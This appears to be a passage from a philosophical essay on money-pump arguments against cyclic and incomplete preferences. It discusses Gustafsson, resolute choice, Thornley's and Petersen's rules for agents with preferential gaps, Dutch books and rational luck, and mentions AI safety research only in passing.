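This can fail at the edge of a gap. Suppose the person has no preference between the orange and the apple plus exactly 20 cents, but would prefer the apple with any more money than that. Taking a penny from the apple's side leaves the gap in place, but taking one from the orange's side closes it, because the apple is now 21 cents ahead. The exploiter can avoid this problem by starting with the apple plus 10 cents, where taking a penny from either side leaves the gap in place. Gustafsson discusses a harder case,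 in which a person cannot compare existing with never having existed, and there seems to be no slightly worse version of never having existed. He sets such cases aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that could result from a decision the person might face.

### The case for leaving gaps

Completeness had critics long before anyone built a forcing money pump against incomplete preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Leonard Savage, Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among those who argued against it as a requirement of rationality. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Aumann thought it perhaps the most questionable of all the axioms. One of his examples was a person who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There need not be an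 exact probability at which this person is indifferent, and they may instead have no preference over a range of probabilities.

Some philosophers trace gaps in preferences to the options themselves. Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and he treated insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of such cases. Ruth Chang argues that these options can be compared because they are "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equally good. Jean-Paul Sartre gave the example of a choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country. A small rise in a soldier's pay would hardly decide it. If Raz or Chang is right about such cases, a person who leaves the two options unranked has judged them correctly, and it would be a mistake to prefer one or treat them as equally good.

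The usual evidence for gaps is a small-improvement argument. A person prefers neither the apple nor the orange, and prefers the apple plus a penny to the apple, but does not prefer the apple plus a penny to the orange. Proponents conclude that the person is not indifferent between the fruits. That inference assumes transitivity, since someone with intransitive preferences could be indifferent between the orange and the apple, and also between the orange and the apple plus a penny. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, find that such arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the person's ranking is complete. Someone with a gap who is offered all three options can take the orange or the apple plus a penny, because they prefer no other option to either.

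Other gaps have more ordinary causes, such as lack of time or the effort needed to work out the answer. Critics have objected that completeness would require people to form an opinion about every possible pair of options, which nobody could do. Gustafsson gives the analogy of a calculator, which does not store the sum of every pair of numbers but has a procedure for finding it. On his account, completeness requires only a procedure that would produce a ranking if the person made the comparison. This is a good answer for pairs that nobody has considered, but it does not cover someone who has thought for a month about two careers and still cannot rank them.

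The preferences in the Precaution Money Pump are coherently extendible, meaning that their gaps can be filled consistently. Most decision theorists require this instead of completeness, according to Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's Stanford Encyclopedia entry on decision theory. If the person ranked every version of the apple above both versions of the orange, they would refuse all four offers and keep the apple for free. If they ranked both versions of the orange above every version of the apple, they would take the orange at the third offer. No consistent way of filling the gaps leads to a payment. Gustafsson can conclude that the gaps themselves are at fault, while a defender of incomplete preferences can conclude that the person may leave the gaps open and only has to choose as if they were filled.

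Two recent arguments against incompleteness involve no exploiter. Suppose a shopper has no preference between keeping her present stock of fruit and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping it and trading two apples for four oranges. Someone offers to toss a coin to decide which trade she makes. On average she would gain one apple and one orange. Theorists usually represent gaps in preferences by a set of utility functions, here one for each rate at which she might reasonably exchange apples for oranges, and say that she prefers one option to another if its expected utility is higher on every function in the set. The coin toss meets this condition, so she prefers it to keeping her stock, even though she prefers neither trade to keeping her stock.

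This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that nobody should prefer one lottery to another unless they prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough range of options cannot satisfy both this principle and Independence. If the shopper keeps the gaps in her preferences, she has to give up one of the two principles no matter what anyone offers her, whereas she loses a penny to an exploiter only if she is offered the right trades.

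The second argument is about the value of lives. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, by Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, considers two people and two lives, a and b, neither of which is better than the other. In one lottery, a coin toss gives both people life a or both people life b. In the other, heads gives the first person a slightly improved version of a and the second person b, while tails gives the first person b and the second person a. The second lottery gives the first person better prospects and the second person equally good ones, so it seems to be better. But none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first lottery, because in every comparison at least one person has a different life that is incomparable with the original. By Negative Dominance, then, the second lottery isn't better. The paper concludes that many kinds of incompleteness in value must be rejected.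 Someone who can't rank an apple and an orange could accept this and still have no ranking of the fruit, since the argument is about which lives are better, not which fruit a person likes.

The dispute has also reached AI research. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for abandoning completeness. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deny that rationality requires conforming to expected utility theory.

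### Caution about unknown odds

Unknown probabilities are another source of gaps. Suppose half the balls in one urn are red and half are black, while a second urn contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn from the first urn than the same ticket for the second, and they have the same preference when the ticket is on black. Some theories explain this ambiguity aversion by saying that these people's preferences are incomplete, in which case Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump applies to them. According to other theories, they can rank every pair of gambles, for example by the lowest expected utility each could have given what they know, so their preferences have no gaps and the pump does not apply to them.

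Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, construct a money pump for this second group. They assume that a person's preferences are complete and transitive, and that once the person has learned something, only the possibilities it leaves open affect how the person compares gambles.

Suppose the person learns whether the balls drawn from the two urns match in colour. If they match, a ticket on either colour pays the same whichever urn it is for, so the person no longer prefers the first urn. If they differ, red from the second urn means black from the first, and vice versa. The person must now regard black from the first urn as at least as good a bet as red, or red as at least as good as black. If black is at least as good, the ticket on red from the second urn has become at least as good as the ticket on red from the first. If red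 is at least as good, the same is true of the tickets on black. So for one of the two colours, the person prefers the first urn now but knows that they will stop preferring it whatever they learn.

Say the colour is red. The person holds the ticket for the first urn, with a one-penny charge attached. They can pay another penny now to keep it without learning anything more. If they refuse, they will learn whether the balls match and can then exchange their ticket for the one on the second urn. They foresee that they would exchange whether or not the balls match, since by then the other ticket will be at least as good and carry no charge. For now, they prefer the first urn by more than two pennies. So they pay, although they could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing every offer.

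Unlike the pump against gaps, this one needs no precaution rule, because the agent prefers one option at every choice. It does not apply to people for whom ambiguity only breaks ties, since they would not pay even a penny to avoid it. Elga and Gustafsson conclude only that sensitivity to ambiguity is irrational if vulnerability to money pumps is. They acknowledge in a footnote that the argument also needs a result showing that people with suitable preferences are safe from money pumps, as well as answers to the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

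## Agents that are offered the trades but follow a rule that avoids the loss

An agent can face a money pump, foresee every offer and still lose no money. Suppose the candidate decides, before he enters the dean's office, to keep contract A and all his money. The dean tries the Upfront Money Pump on him, and he refuses all three offers. His preferences are still cyclic, but he has paid the dean nothing.

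The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in the 1980s and called it resolute choice. Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but he denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality governs individual actions, not series of them. Gustafsson needs a stronger claim, because his argument fails if an otherwise rational agent could stick to a plan and pay nothing. So he has to answer all six versions of resolute choice.

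### Sticking to a plan with cyclic preferences

The candidate can't get through the Upfront Money Pump without either paying or choosing against one of his preferences. If he doesn't pay, he ends up with A, B or C. If he keeps A, he turned down C at the third offer, although he prefers C to A. If he leaves with C, he turned down B at the second offer, knowing that he would go on to take C, although he prefers B to C. If he leaves with B, he turned down A− at the first offer, knowing that he would go on to take B, although he prefers A− to B.

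On the simplest version of resolute choice, the Counter-Preferential Approach, the candidate follows his plan and keeps A even though he prefers C. Gustafsson objects that the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the candidate cares about, so if he prefers C all things considered, he has no remaining reason to follow the plan. David Gauthier defended the approach by comparing the plan with what would have happened without it: the candidate would have paid the dean $20 and ended up with A−, and he prefers A to A−. Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer applies by the third offer, when the alternative to keeping A is taking C.

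That answer assumes decision-tree separability. Gauthier judges ways of choosing by their results, and by that standard the candidate's way of choosing saves him $20. Gustafsson instead judges the choice of A over C by itself. His reply gives someone who already accepts Gauthier's standard little reason to change their mind.

Other versions try to remove the conflict between the plan and the preference. On the Revision Approach, the candidate changes his preferences when he adopts the plan, so he no longer has the cyclic preferences he was supposed to be defending. On the Constraint Approach, adopting the plan makes him unable to depart from it. But deciding to refuse an offer doesn't make anyone unable to accept it. If he really can make himself unable to trade, for example by paying a lawyer to block any exchange, then he has an option that the original decision tree did not contain. The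 exploiter can choose a situation in which that option is expensive, such as one where the lawyer charges $50 and paying the dean costs less.

The candidate might instead care about being steadfast. McClennen at one point described this as a second-order preference that outweighs the others, but Gustafsson points out that anything the candidate cares about belongs among his overall preferences. The candidate then prefers keeping A and sticking to his plan over taking C and abandoning it, so he loses nothing and never chooses against a preference. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to care about steadfastness for its own sake, as he does with other fine-grained descriptions of outcomes. Any reasons the candidate had for the plan no longer apply at the third offer, and having made a plan is not itself a reason to follow it.

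The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Once the coin has come up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although she could still give it to Benjamin. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from a treat given unfairly. This explains the mother's preferences well, but it makes his position on plans harder to defend, because he allows people to care about fairness and about not being cowards, and many people care in much the same way about keeping their resolutions.

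Arif Ahmed proposed another rule, called self-regulation. An agent following this rule avoids, where it can, any option that might lead through permissible choices to a result it would not have picked from all the available results at once. To apply this to the candidate, we need to know what someone with cyclic preferences would pick from a larger set. One suggestion is to exclude an option if the agent prefers some other option both to that option and to everything that option beats. The candidate prefers A to A− and to B, the only option A− beats. So he would not pick A− from the full set, and under self-regulation he must refuse the dean's first offer.

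Gustafsson replies that the backward induction argument for paying applies to this agent too, so refusing is irrational given its preferences. Ahmed answers that such agents avoid exploitation even if they are irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant, because his question is whether rationality requires preferences to be acyclic. Both claims can be true, since the dean can't make money from a self-regulating candidate even if the candidate is irrational.

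Some people also have cyclic preferences for a reason they would be reluctant to give up. Suppose a committed democrat prefers one policy to another whenever a majority does. If a third of the voters rank the policies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and so does the democrat. Herlitz (2020), in *Non-transitive better than relations and rational choice*, argues that if the reasons for a standpoint that ranks options non-transitively are strong enough, we should keep the standpoint and revise how we make decisions. On that view, the democrat could adopt a rule for choosing among the three policies and still use majority rule to compare any two. The democrat would sometimes have to enact a policy that most voters like less than another available one, but every choice among the three has that defect.

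### A rule for agents with preferential gaps

The Conservative Approach, the sixth version of resolute choice, is less demanding because it requires an agent to follow its plan only as long as it does not prefer to deviate. This doesn't help the candidate, who prefers C when the third offer comes, but it does help the person who can't rank an apple and an orange.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule for such agents that does not mention plans. An agent should never choose an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, a person who goes on to the second choice has turned down the apple. The rule then excludes A−, and they take the orange. They had no preference between the orange and A−, so the rule does not override any preference of theirs.

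A simpler policy also avoids the loss in that pump. The AI researcher John Wentworth once described an agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. For example, it won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. He saw nothing wrong with such an agent and thought it need not be exploitable. It would keep the apple in the Single-Souring Money Pump, and also in the Precaution Money Pump, where someone who follows Gustafsson's precaution rule pays a penny.

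An agent following Wentworth's policy can miss an improvement that it could reach only through a trade it has no preference about. Suppose it has mushroom pizza and prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. Someone offers to swap its mushroom for anchovy, and would then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The agent refuses the first trade because anchovy is no improvement, so it never gets the second offer and keeps mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. It has not paid anyone, so this is not a money pump in the usual sense, but it has done worse than it could have by its own preferences. Wentworth later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, he held that incomplete preferences do commit an agent to a dominated strategy.

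Thornley replied that the fault is in the policy, not the preferences. He added a forward-looking second half to his rule, which says that an agent should not settle for anything it strictly disprefers to an option it will still be able to reach. An agent that knows about the pepperoni will then accept the anchovy, and may later take the pepperoni or keep the anchovy. If it thinks the second offer has only an even chance of coming, it can treat the anchovy as a lottery that might lead to pepperoni. It may have no preference between that lottery and the mushroom pizza, in which case neither choice is a mistake. If it has no idea that the second offer is coming, its loss is like that of a person who didn't buy a lottery ticket that turned out to win.

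The forward-looking half is also necessary in the Precaution Money Pump. The first offer is to end the series for a penny. The person has not turned anything down yet, so the backward-looking half alone would let them pay. With both halves, the series goes as follows.

| Offer | Excluded by the rule | Reason | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: A− | A− | They can still get A | Refuses |
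| Second: A−− | A−− | They turned down A− | Refuses |
| Third: B | Nothing | They prefer neither A nor B | Accepts or refuses |
| Fourth: B− | B− | They turned down B | Refuses and keeps A |

The person ends with the apple or the orange and has paid nothing. They never refused something they preferred to what they would get instead. For example, at the fourth offer they refused B− and kept the apple, and they have no preference between those two.

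Thornley has a short proof that the backward-looking half of the rule never forces an agent to choose against a strict preference. Suppose an agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It prefers X to Y, so the rule excludes Y and the agent must take Z. This would go against a strict preference only if the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would be worse than X, so an agent that looks ahead would have taken X. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will meet, and that it can use backward induction.

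An agent whose strict preferences contain no cycle can always find at least one result, among those available at the start, to which it prefers no other. If it plans to get that result, it will never meet an alternative that it prefers, because everything it could switch to later was already available when it made the plan. The rule cannot rescue the candidate, because for each of the three contracts there is another that he prefers. Davidson and colleagues made this complaint about Mr. S. before they described taking any money from him.

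### How little coherence the escape requires

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved a more general result. The essay defends Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to make AI systems willing to be shut down, but the theorems apply to any agent. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first sets aside every plan that is unacceptable by its present preferences. It then picks any remaining plan that was not already worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. The second step only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose against a preference.

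The theorems require preferences that satisfy a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. The agent's preferences may have gaps and need not be transitive, but if it ranks options in a loop, each at least as high as the next, none of those rankings can be strict. Preferences meet this condition exactly when they are coherently extendible to a complete and transitive ranking, so the candidate fails it. The coffee drinker also fails it, because their two indifferences and one strict preference form such a loop.

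If such an agent knows the whole decision tree and its preferences stay the same, Dynamic Strong Maximality always leads it to an outcome that was not worse than any other available at the start. This holds even if the agent makes a new plan at every step and doesn't predict whether it will follow that plan. The theorem extends to trees with chance events, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent uses backward induction, that condition is unnecessary, so the theorem covers even cases in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. Petersen also shows that the rule's second step matters, because an agent that used backward induction with the first step alone could still end up with something worse than it might have had.

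Real agents seldom know the whole decision tree. Suppose someone turns down a job at $60,000 for a post abroad that they cannot rank against it, and the post then unexpectedly falls through. Their only remaining options are a job at $55,000 and unemployment. They prefer the job they turned down to both, so Thornley's rule, read literally, forbids both. The sensible choice is to take the $55,000 job. Petersen notes that new information can leave any agent regretting an earlier choice, even one with complete preferences, and such a loss is little evidence against incomplete preferences. Still, the guarantee that the rule never conflicts with a preference does not cover surprises like this.

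Avoiding money pumps may require even less consistency than Petersen assumes. In 2001 the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps, along with a requirement of "maximal opportunism". They showed that behaviour can meet both standards while satisfying none of the usual assumptions about consistency. To show that some complete and transitive ranking could account for the agent's choices, and that those choices obeyed the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to Independence, they had to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism.

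Gustafsson can accept this theorem, since he claims that agents with incoherent preferences either pay or are irrational in some other respect. But anyone who wants to infer coherence from the mere fact that an agent doesn't lose money needs more premises, and Cubitt and Sugden's extra conditions give an idea of how much more they must assume.

### Does the agent behave as if it had no gaps?

Wentworth raised a different objection in a comment on Petersen's essay. As he understands the rule, the agent picks one of its acceptable plans at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Nobody could predict which complete preferences it would imitate, but he does not think this matters much. If he is right, an agent that follows the rule keeps its preference gaps but behaves much as if it had none.

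Petersen and Eric Chen had tried to answer this worry in the essay, with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up. But the mule found both options acceptable and had to pick one, so being predictable doesn't mean that it prefers hay.

Repeating the offer would show the difference between a gap and a preference. Suppose a person can choose between an apple, an apple plus a penny, and an orange, and takes the orange. If they preferred the orange, they would take it the next time too, but a person with a gap might take the apple plus a penny. A gap also differs from indifference. A person who was indifferent between the orange and the apple plus a penny would always choose the orange over the plain apple, but a person with a gap might not.

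Thornley's rule has a similar effect on behaviour. A person who has turned down the apple will choose the orange over A−, but might choose A− over the orange if nobody had offered them the apple first. Someone with complete preferences who preferred the orange to A− would choose the orange in both situations. So to find out whether an agent has a gap, an observer has to offer it the same pair of options after different histories, or at least more than once.

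Part of this dispute is about what a preference is. If preferring the orange to A− just means reliably choosing the orange in the circumstances at hand, a person who adopts the rule acquires that preference by turning down the apple. Thornley has suggested a more demanding test, under which someone who prefers the orange would also take opportunities to raise their chance of getting it and lower their chance of getting A−. A person who avoids A− only because of what they turned down need not do that. If preferences are instead mental rankings, a person can follow the rule without preferring the orange, because they can follow it without ranking the orange above A−.

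Wentworth's objection has more force over a long series of unexpected choices. Suppose the person picks the orange over the apple, thinking this is their last choice, and someone then offers them A− for the orange. If they remember the apple, they will refuse. As they turn down more options, there will be more pairs of options for which their past choices determine which one they take. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves that it has limits. Trammelling does not occur when the tree turns out to be longer than the agent thought but contains no new results. When new results do appear, the agent's remaining freedom depends on how its options divide into classes, where it can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. With three classes, such as apples, oranges and pears with various sums of money, its choice will always remain open among at least three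 options.

These limits assume that comparability is transitive, meaning that an agent who can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. The classes don't exist without this assumption, and many ordinary gaps violate it. The person with the fruit cannot compare the apple with the orange, but they can compare the apple with the same apple plus a thousand dollars, and would surely prefer the apple plus the money to the orange. Petersen's bound therefore covers only gaps that no amount of money would close. If a large enough payment would close them, we can't use the bound to work out how many of the agent's gaps would remain visible in its behaviour after years of choices.

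### One trade at a time or the whole package

A resolute agent treats a series of offers as one decision. Critics of money pumps have asked why anyone should do otherwise, and the best-known discussion concerns bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable given an agent's degrees of belief but together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 60 per cent confident that it won't might pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 and get a dollar back.

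Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who would accept each of these bets alone need not accept both together. They may think each ticket is worth 60 cents without thinking that the pair is worth $1.20, especially when they can see that the pair always pays a dollar. Likewise, the candidate in the dean's original series is willing to pay $20 for each exchange, but if the dean offered him all three together, he would notice that he was paying $60 to exchange A for A. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* finds the same objection in a 1978 article by Henry Kyburg, but maintains that Dutch book arguments have more value than most of their critics think.

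Schick's point is decisive against a pump that relies on the agent accepting several trades without adding them up. It is weaker against the Upfront Money Pump, where the candidate makes a single payment and knows exactly what he gets for it, so he has no package to refuse. Rabinowicz makes a broader point that still applies. He argues that the set-ups in pragmatic arguments of this kind work only on agents who decide issues one by one. The candidate pays at the first offer because he treats his later decisions as facts to predict. If he could settle all three offers at once, he would have no reason to choose A−, since A would be among his options.

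Whether he ought to settle them together depends on what instrumental rationality is, and Johanna Thoma has argued that money pumps exploit the lack of a clear answer. Her paper *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) is about a different kind of separability from the one that concerns decision trees. This kind requires, roughly, that what would happen in one event not affect how an agent ranks its options in another, and it is closely connected with Independence.

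Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They enter a draw with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. If they get through, they can choose between a certain $1 million and an even chance of $3 million. Before the draw, they would like to commit to the gamble, because that gives them a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall rather than a two-in-three chance of $1 million. But they foresee that they will take the certain million if they get through. So they would pay a small fee in advance to commit to the gamble, although they could choose it later for free.

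Thoma asks whether this person's attitude to risk is one of their ends or only a way of pursuing outcomes. If they value certainty for its own sake, losing money is not enough to show that they have served their ends badly. If they care only about outcomes, they can stick to the gamble after the draw without giving up anything they value for its own sake. They avoid the fee and don't need to change their preferences. On her account, the argument fails either way. It seems convincing only if we judge each choice by the person's preferences among gambles but judge the whole series by what they end up with.

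Gustafsson's treatment of the Counter-Preferential Approach indicates that he would reject Thoma's second possibility. He holds that an agent's preferences over outcomes and prospects should together capture everything it cares about. If so, a person who prefers the certain million but takes the gamble has acted against what they care about. Gustafsson would then have to say what is wrong with the person who values certainty and pays the fee. His answer is the premise that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, but if Thoma's first possibility is right, that premise may be false.

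Her dilemma helps the candidate less. He is choosing between contracts, not gambles, so his preferences concern the outcomes themselves. The contracts are all he can get, so it is hard to see how he could prefer C to A merely as a means to something else he wants.

### What is left to criticise

The resolute candidate never loses money, but a critic can still object that whichever plan the candidate makes, including the one he followed, he prefers another he could have made. This is a reason to doubt that his preferences can guide him when all three contracts are available, and it does not depend on money pumps.

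The person with the apple and the orange has no such difficulty. They can choose a plan to which they prefer no other and follow it without ever wanting to do something else. Gustafsson's remaining criticism is that abandoning the plan would not be irrational. At the fourth offer of the Precaution Money Pump, the person chooses between the apple and B−. They had a reason not to plan for B− while they could still have the orange, but that reason is gone, and they do not prefer the apple to B−. So, he says, taking B− would not be irrational, even though it would make their earlier refusal of the orange look irrational.

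This shows at most that the person is free to break the rule, not that following it is wrong. Gustafsson needs only the weaker claim, because the Conservative Approach blocks his argument only if rationality requires agents to follow it. If rationality merely permits them to, taking B− remains a rational option, and the person still violates his precaution rule by refusing the orange, however certain it is that they will keep the apple. Those who accept his derivation of the precaution rule will therefore find fault with an agent that has never lost any money and never will. They will fault it for relying on a later choice that rationality did not require, even though the only burden on the agent is the effort of remembering what it has turned down and looking ahead to what it can still get.

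## Whether it matters that the trades will probably never be offered

Suppose a second candidate has the same cyclic preferences as the first and follows no rule that would protect him. He would pay $20 at the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump. But his dean is honest and nobody makes him the offers, so his preferences never cost him any money. Gustafsson thinks this candidate is just as irrational as the candidate who pays.

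### The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability

Gustafsson's view depends on a premise he calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. According to this principle, if a combination of preferences would, in some possible situation, force whoever has it to violate a requirement of rationality, then that combination is irrational in every possible situation, even where it does no harm. The probability of the bad situation does not matter.

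Applied to the two candidates, the argument runs as follows.

1. The Upfront Money Pump is a possible situation.
2. In that situation, someone with cyclic preferences violates a requirement of rationality whatever he does. If he pays, he knowingly pays for what he could have kept for free. If he doesn't pay, he chooses against his preferences at some point.
3. The second candidate has the same preferences as the first and differs only in never meeting a crooked dean.
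4. There is no rational luck: whether someone is rational does not depend on the situation they happen to be in.
5. So the second candidate is irrational too, and the fault lies in the preferences that he shares with the first.

A critic could agree that luck makes no difference but hold that both candidates have faultless preferences and that only the payment is irrational. But the first candidate reasons correctly from his preferences. If they are also faultless, he has made no mistake before he enters the office, yet he has no rational option once he is there. Gustafsson's principle rules this out. Anyone who rejects the principle has to accept that a perfectly rational person could end up with no rational option.

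The last step also assumes that the fault is in the preferences and not in acting on them. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), which argues that both kinds of argument fail, illustrates the problem with a man who eats nothing but mud and leaves for a week whenever he falls in love. He makes himself ill, but we would call his response to love irrational, not the love itself. The natural reply is that being in love is no reason to eat mud, whereas a rational person does choose what they prefer.

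The essay uses this reply against the argument. If the argument succeeds, the candidate's preferences are irrational, and rationality surely requires him to correct them before he chooses. But then it does not require him to act on them and pay, so one of the argument's premises is false. This is a good objection to the claim that the candidate ought, all things considered, to pay. But Gustafsson can rely on the weaker claim that while the candidate keeps his cyclic preferences, every choice open to him breaks some requirement. That can be true even if he ought to give them up.

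### Moral luck and rational luck

Gustafsson compares the denial of rational luck with the debate about moral luck that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel began in 1976. In one of Nagel's examples, a man left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and lived there quietly, but might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. Williams imagined a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who deserts his family to paint in Tahiti and can justify this to himself only if he turns out to be a great artist.

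Neither philosopher gives Gustafsson much support. Both thought that luck does affect how we judge people. We condemn the officer for what he did, but not the emigrant for what he might have done. Nagel found this paradoxical, because it also seems wrong to judge people for what they cannot control, but he did not think we could just stop judging this way. Williams's example of the painter helps Gustafsson even less, because asking whether the painter can justify his choice to himself is close to asking whether the choice was rational.

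Unlike the emigrant, who may never have had any of the cruelty that life in Germany would have brought out in him, the second candidate already has cyclic preferences. A closer comparison is with two people who set out to rob the same bank on different days, one of whom finds the doors locked. Only the other is a thief, but most of us would think equally badly of their intentions. Gustafsson's argument requires the same kind of judgement about the candidates' preferences. He can admit that only the first candidate has *done* anything irrational.

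### The likelihood objection

Richard Pettigrew objected in 2020 that an agent may think they are unlikely ever to face a money pump. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, develops the same objection for bets. Visiting Venice exposes a traveller to the possibility of a painful death there, but a sensible traveller would not stay away for that reason alone. They would want to know how likely the death is and how much they would enjoy the trip. Likewise, the mere possibility of a bookmaker who exploits incoherent beliefs should not affect anyone's decisions. A person would give the threat weight only if they believed that such a bookmaker may exist, that he has bad intentions and that he will take whichever side of each bet he needs. Hájek adds that a theory of rational belief should not require people to be paranoid about their neighbours.

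He also observes that a fool or a kindly benefactor could offer the same bets by accident. This makes losses a little more likely than if only a cunning bookmaker could cause them. But a pump requires particular offers in a particular order, and there is no reason to expect such sequences to occur often by chance.

Losses can also be rare because an agent doesn't always act on its beliefs. The 2019 essay gives the example of someone with degrees of belief in 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which must be true. Each degree of belief is 1/1,001, so they add up to slightly less than one and violate the probability calculus. Suppose each has a 99 per cent chance of producing the bet that it should, independently of the others. A guaranteed loss requires all 1,000 bets, and the chance that the person makes every one is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The essay questions how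 irrational beliefs are if they lead to a sure loss so rarely, even when somebody offers all the bets.

The example depends heavily on the number of bets. The dean's original series needs only three trades, so at 99 per cent each it would succeed about 97 times in 100. A cycle through 1,000 options would be as safe as the 1,000 beliefs, but it is hard to see why a longer cycle should be more rational than a shorter one.

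Gustafsson also cites Derek Parfit's (2011) objection that cyclic preferences may have good effects as well as bad ones. Halstead (2015) argues in *The Impotence of the Value Pump* that losing out in a money pump gives us no reason to believe that someone is irrational. Gustafsson attributes to Halstead the point that bad practical results need not be a sign of irrationality. He replies to all three critics that his argument is not about whether preferences are useful or harmful.

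This answers Pettigrew's and Parfit's objections if we accept the principle. It does less to answer Halstead, who can grant that Gustafsson is not counting harms and still ask why this loss is evidence of a fault when so many others aren't. Gustafsson has to say that the candidate, unlike the victim of a burglary or a bad harvest, brings the loss on himself with full knowledge of the offers. Someone who doubts that this makes the candidate irrational won't be persuaded by the principle either, because it only extends the verdict from the dean's office to all other situations.

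### An agent alone on an island

A castaway prefers mangoes to coconuts, coconuts to crabs, and crabs to mangoes. She has nobody to trade with and knows that no ship will come, so the likelihood objection is as strong as it can be. By Gustafsson's principle, her preferences are still irrational, because she could have had them somewhere with a market.

Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, offers a way to fault an agent with cyclic preferences that doesn't depend on how she would treat a trader who does not exist. Faulting her for that may seem absurd. Like Davidson and colleagues, Levy faults Mr. S. for having no choice that would satisfy him, whether or not anybody can manipulate him. On Levy's account, preferences are supposed to enable a person to make a stable choice, and cyclic ones can't do this. His argument doesn't need exploitation, which is a consequence of that defect.

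The castaway may well face this difficulty, if crabs come in on the tide while both fruits are ripe. But suppose the seasons never coincide, so she only ever has two of the three foods to choose from and can always take the one she prefers. To call her preferences defective, Levy too must then appeal to a situation she will never be in. This is easier to accept than an appeal to the dean, because a smoke alarm with a flat battery is defective even in a house that never catches fire. But preferences may not have a function in the way that smoke alarms do, and someone who picks every meal without trouble might reasonably doubt that hers have failed.

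### Cycles that nobody could pump

The principle covers only possible situations, so it does not apply to a cycle that no possible series of offers could exploit. John Broome describes a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but would go mountaineering rather than stay at home as a coward. As it stands, this example contains no cycle, though it seems to provide one of this kind.

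Now suppose this person also prefers mountaineering to the option of staying at home *when Rome is the only alternative*. This completes a cycle, but nobody could offer that choice, because if mountaineering is available, Rome is not the only alternative. Gustafsson calls preferences non-practical if they rank two options that nobody could choose between. To make the last offer of the Upfront Money Pump, an exploiter would have to offer this impossible choice.

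Gustafsson replies that only the cowardice makes a difference to the outcome. So staying at home when Rome is the only alternative is the same outcome as staying at home without being a coward, and someone could have to choose between that outcome and mountaineering. For example, a climber who has just come back from a dangerous ascent could spend the next weekend at home without being a coward. If the person would still rather go mountaineering, the cycle is real and the pump works, but if they would rather stay at home, they have no cycle.

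This answer relies on Gustafsson's limits on what it is reasonable to care about. Someone who rejects those limits, and thinks a person may care about the available alternatives for their own sake, can keep cyclic preferences that no one could exploit. Levy's argument would not apply to those preferences either, since nobody could offer all three options in the cycle at once.

Another example comes from population ethics. Many people prefer population A, in which a large number of people have excellent lives, to population Z, in which many more people have lives barely worth living. They prefer Z to A+, which contains everyone in Z. In A+, the people from A keep their excellent lives, but the others have slightly worse lives than in Z, and there is less well-being overall. They also prefer A+ to A, because the additional lives are worth living. To pump these preferences, an exploiter would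 need to be able to bring the same additional people into existence at more than one point in the series. Some philosophers hold that nobody could have come into existence through any chain of causes except the actual one, which would make the pump impossible.

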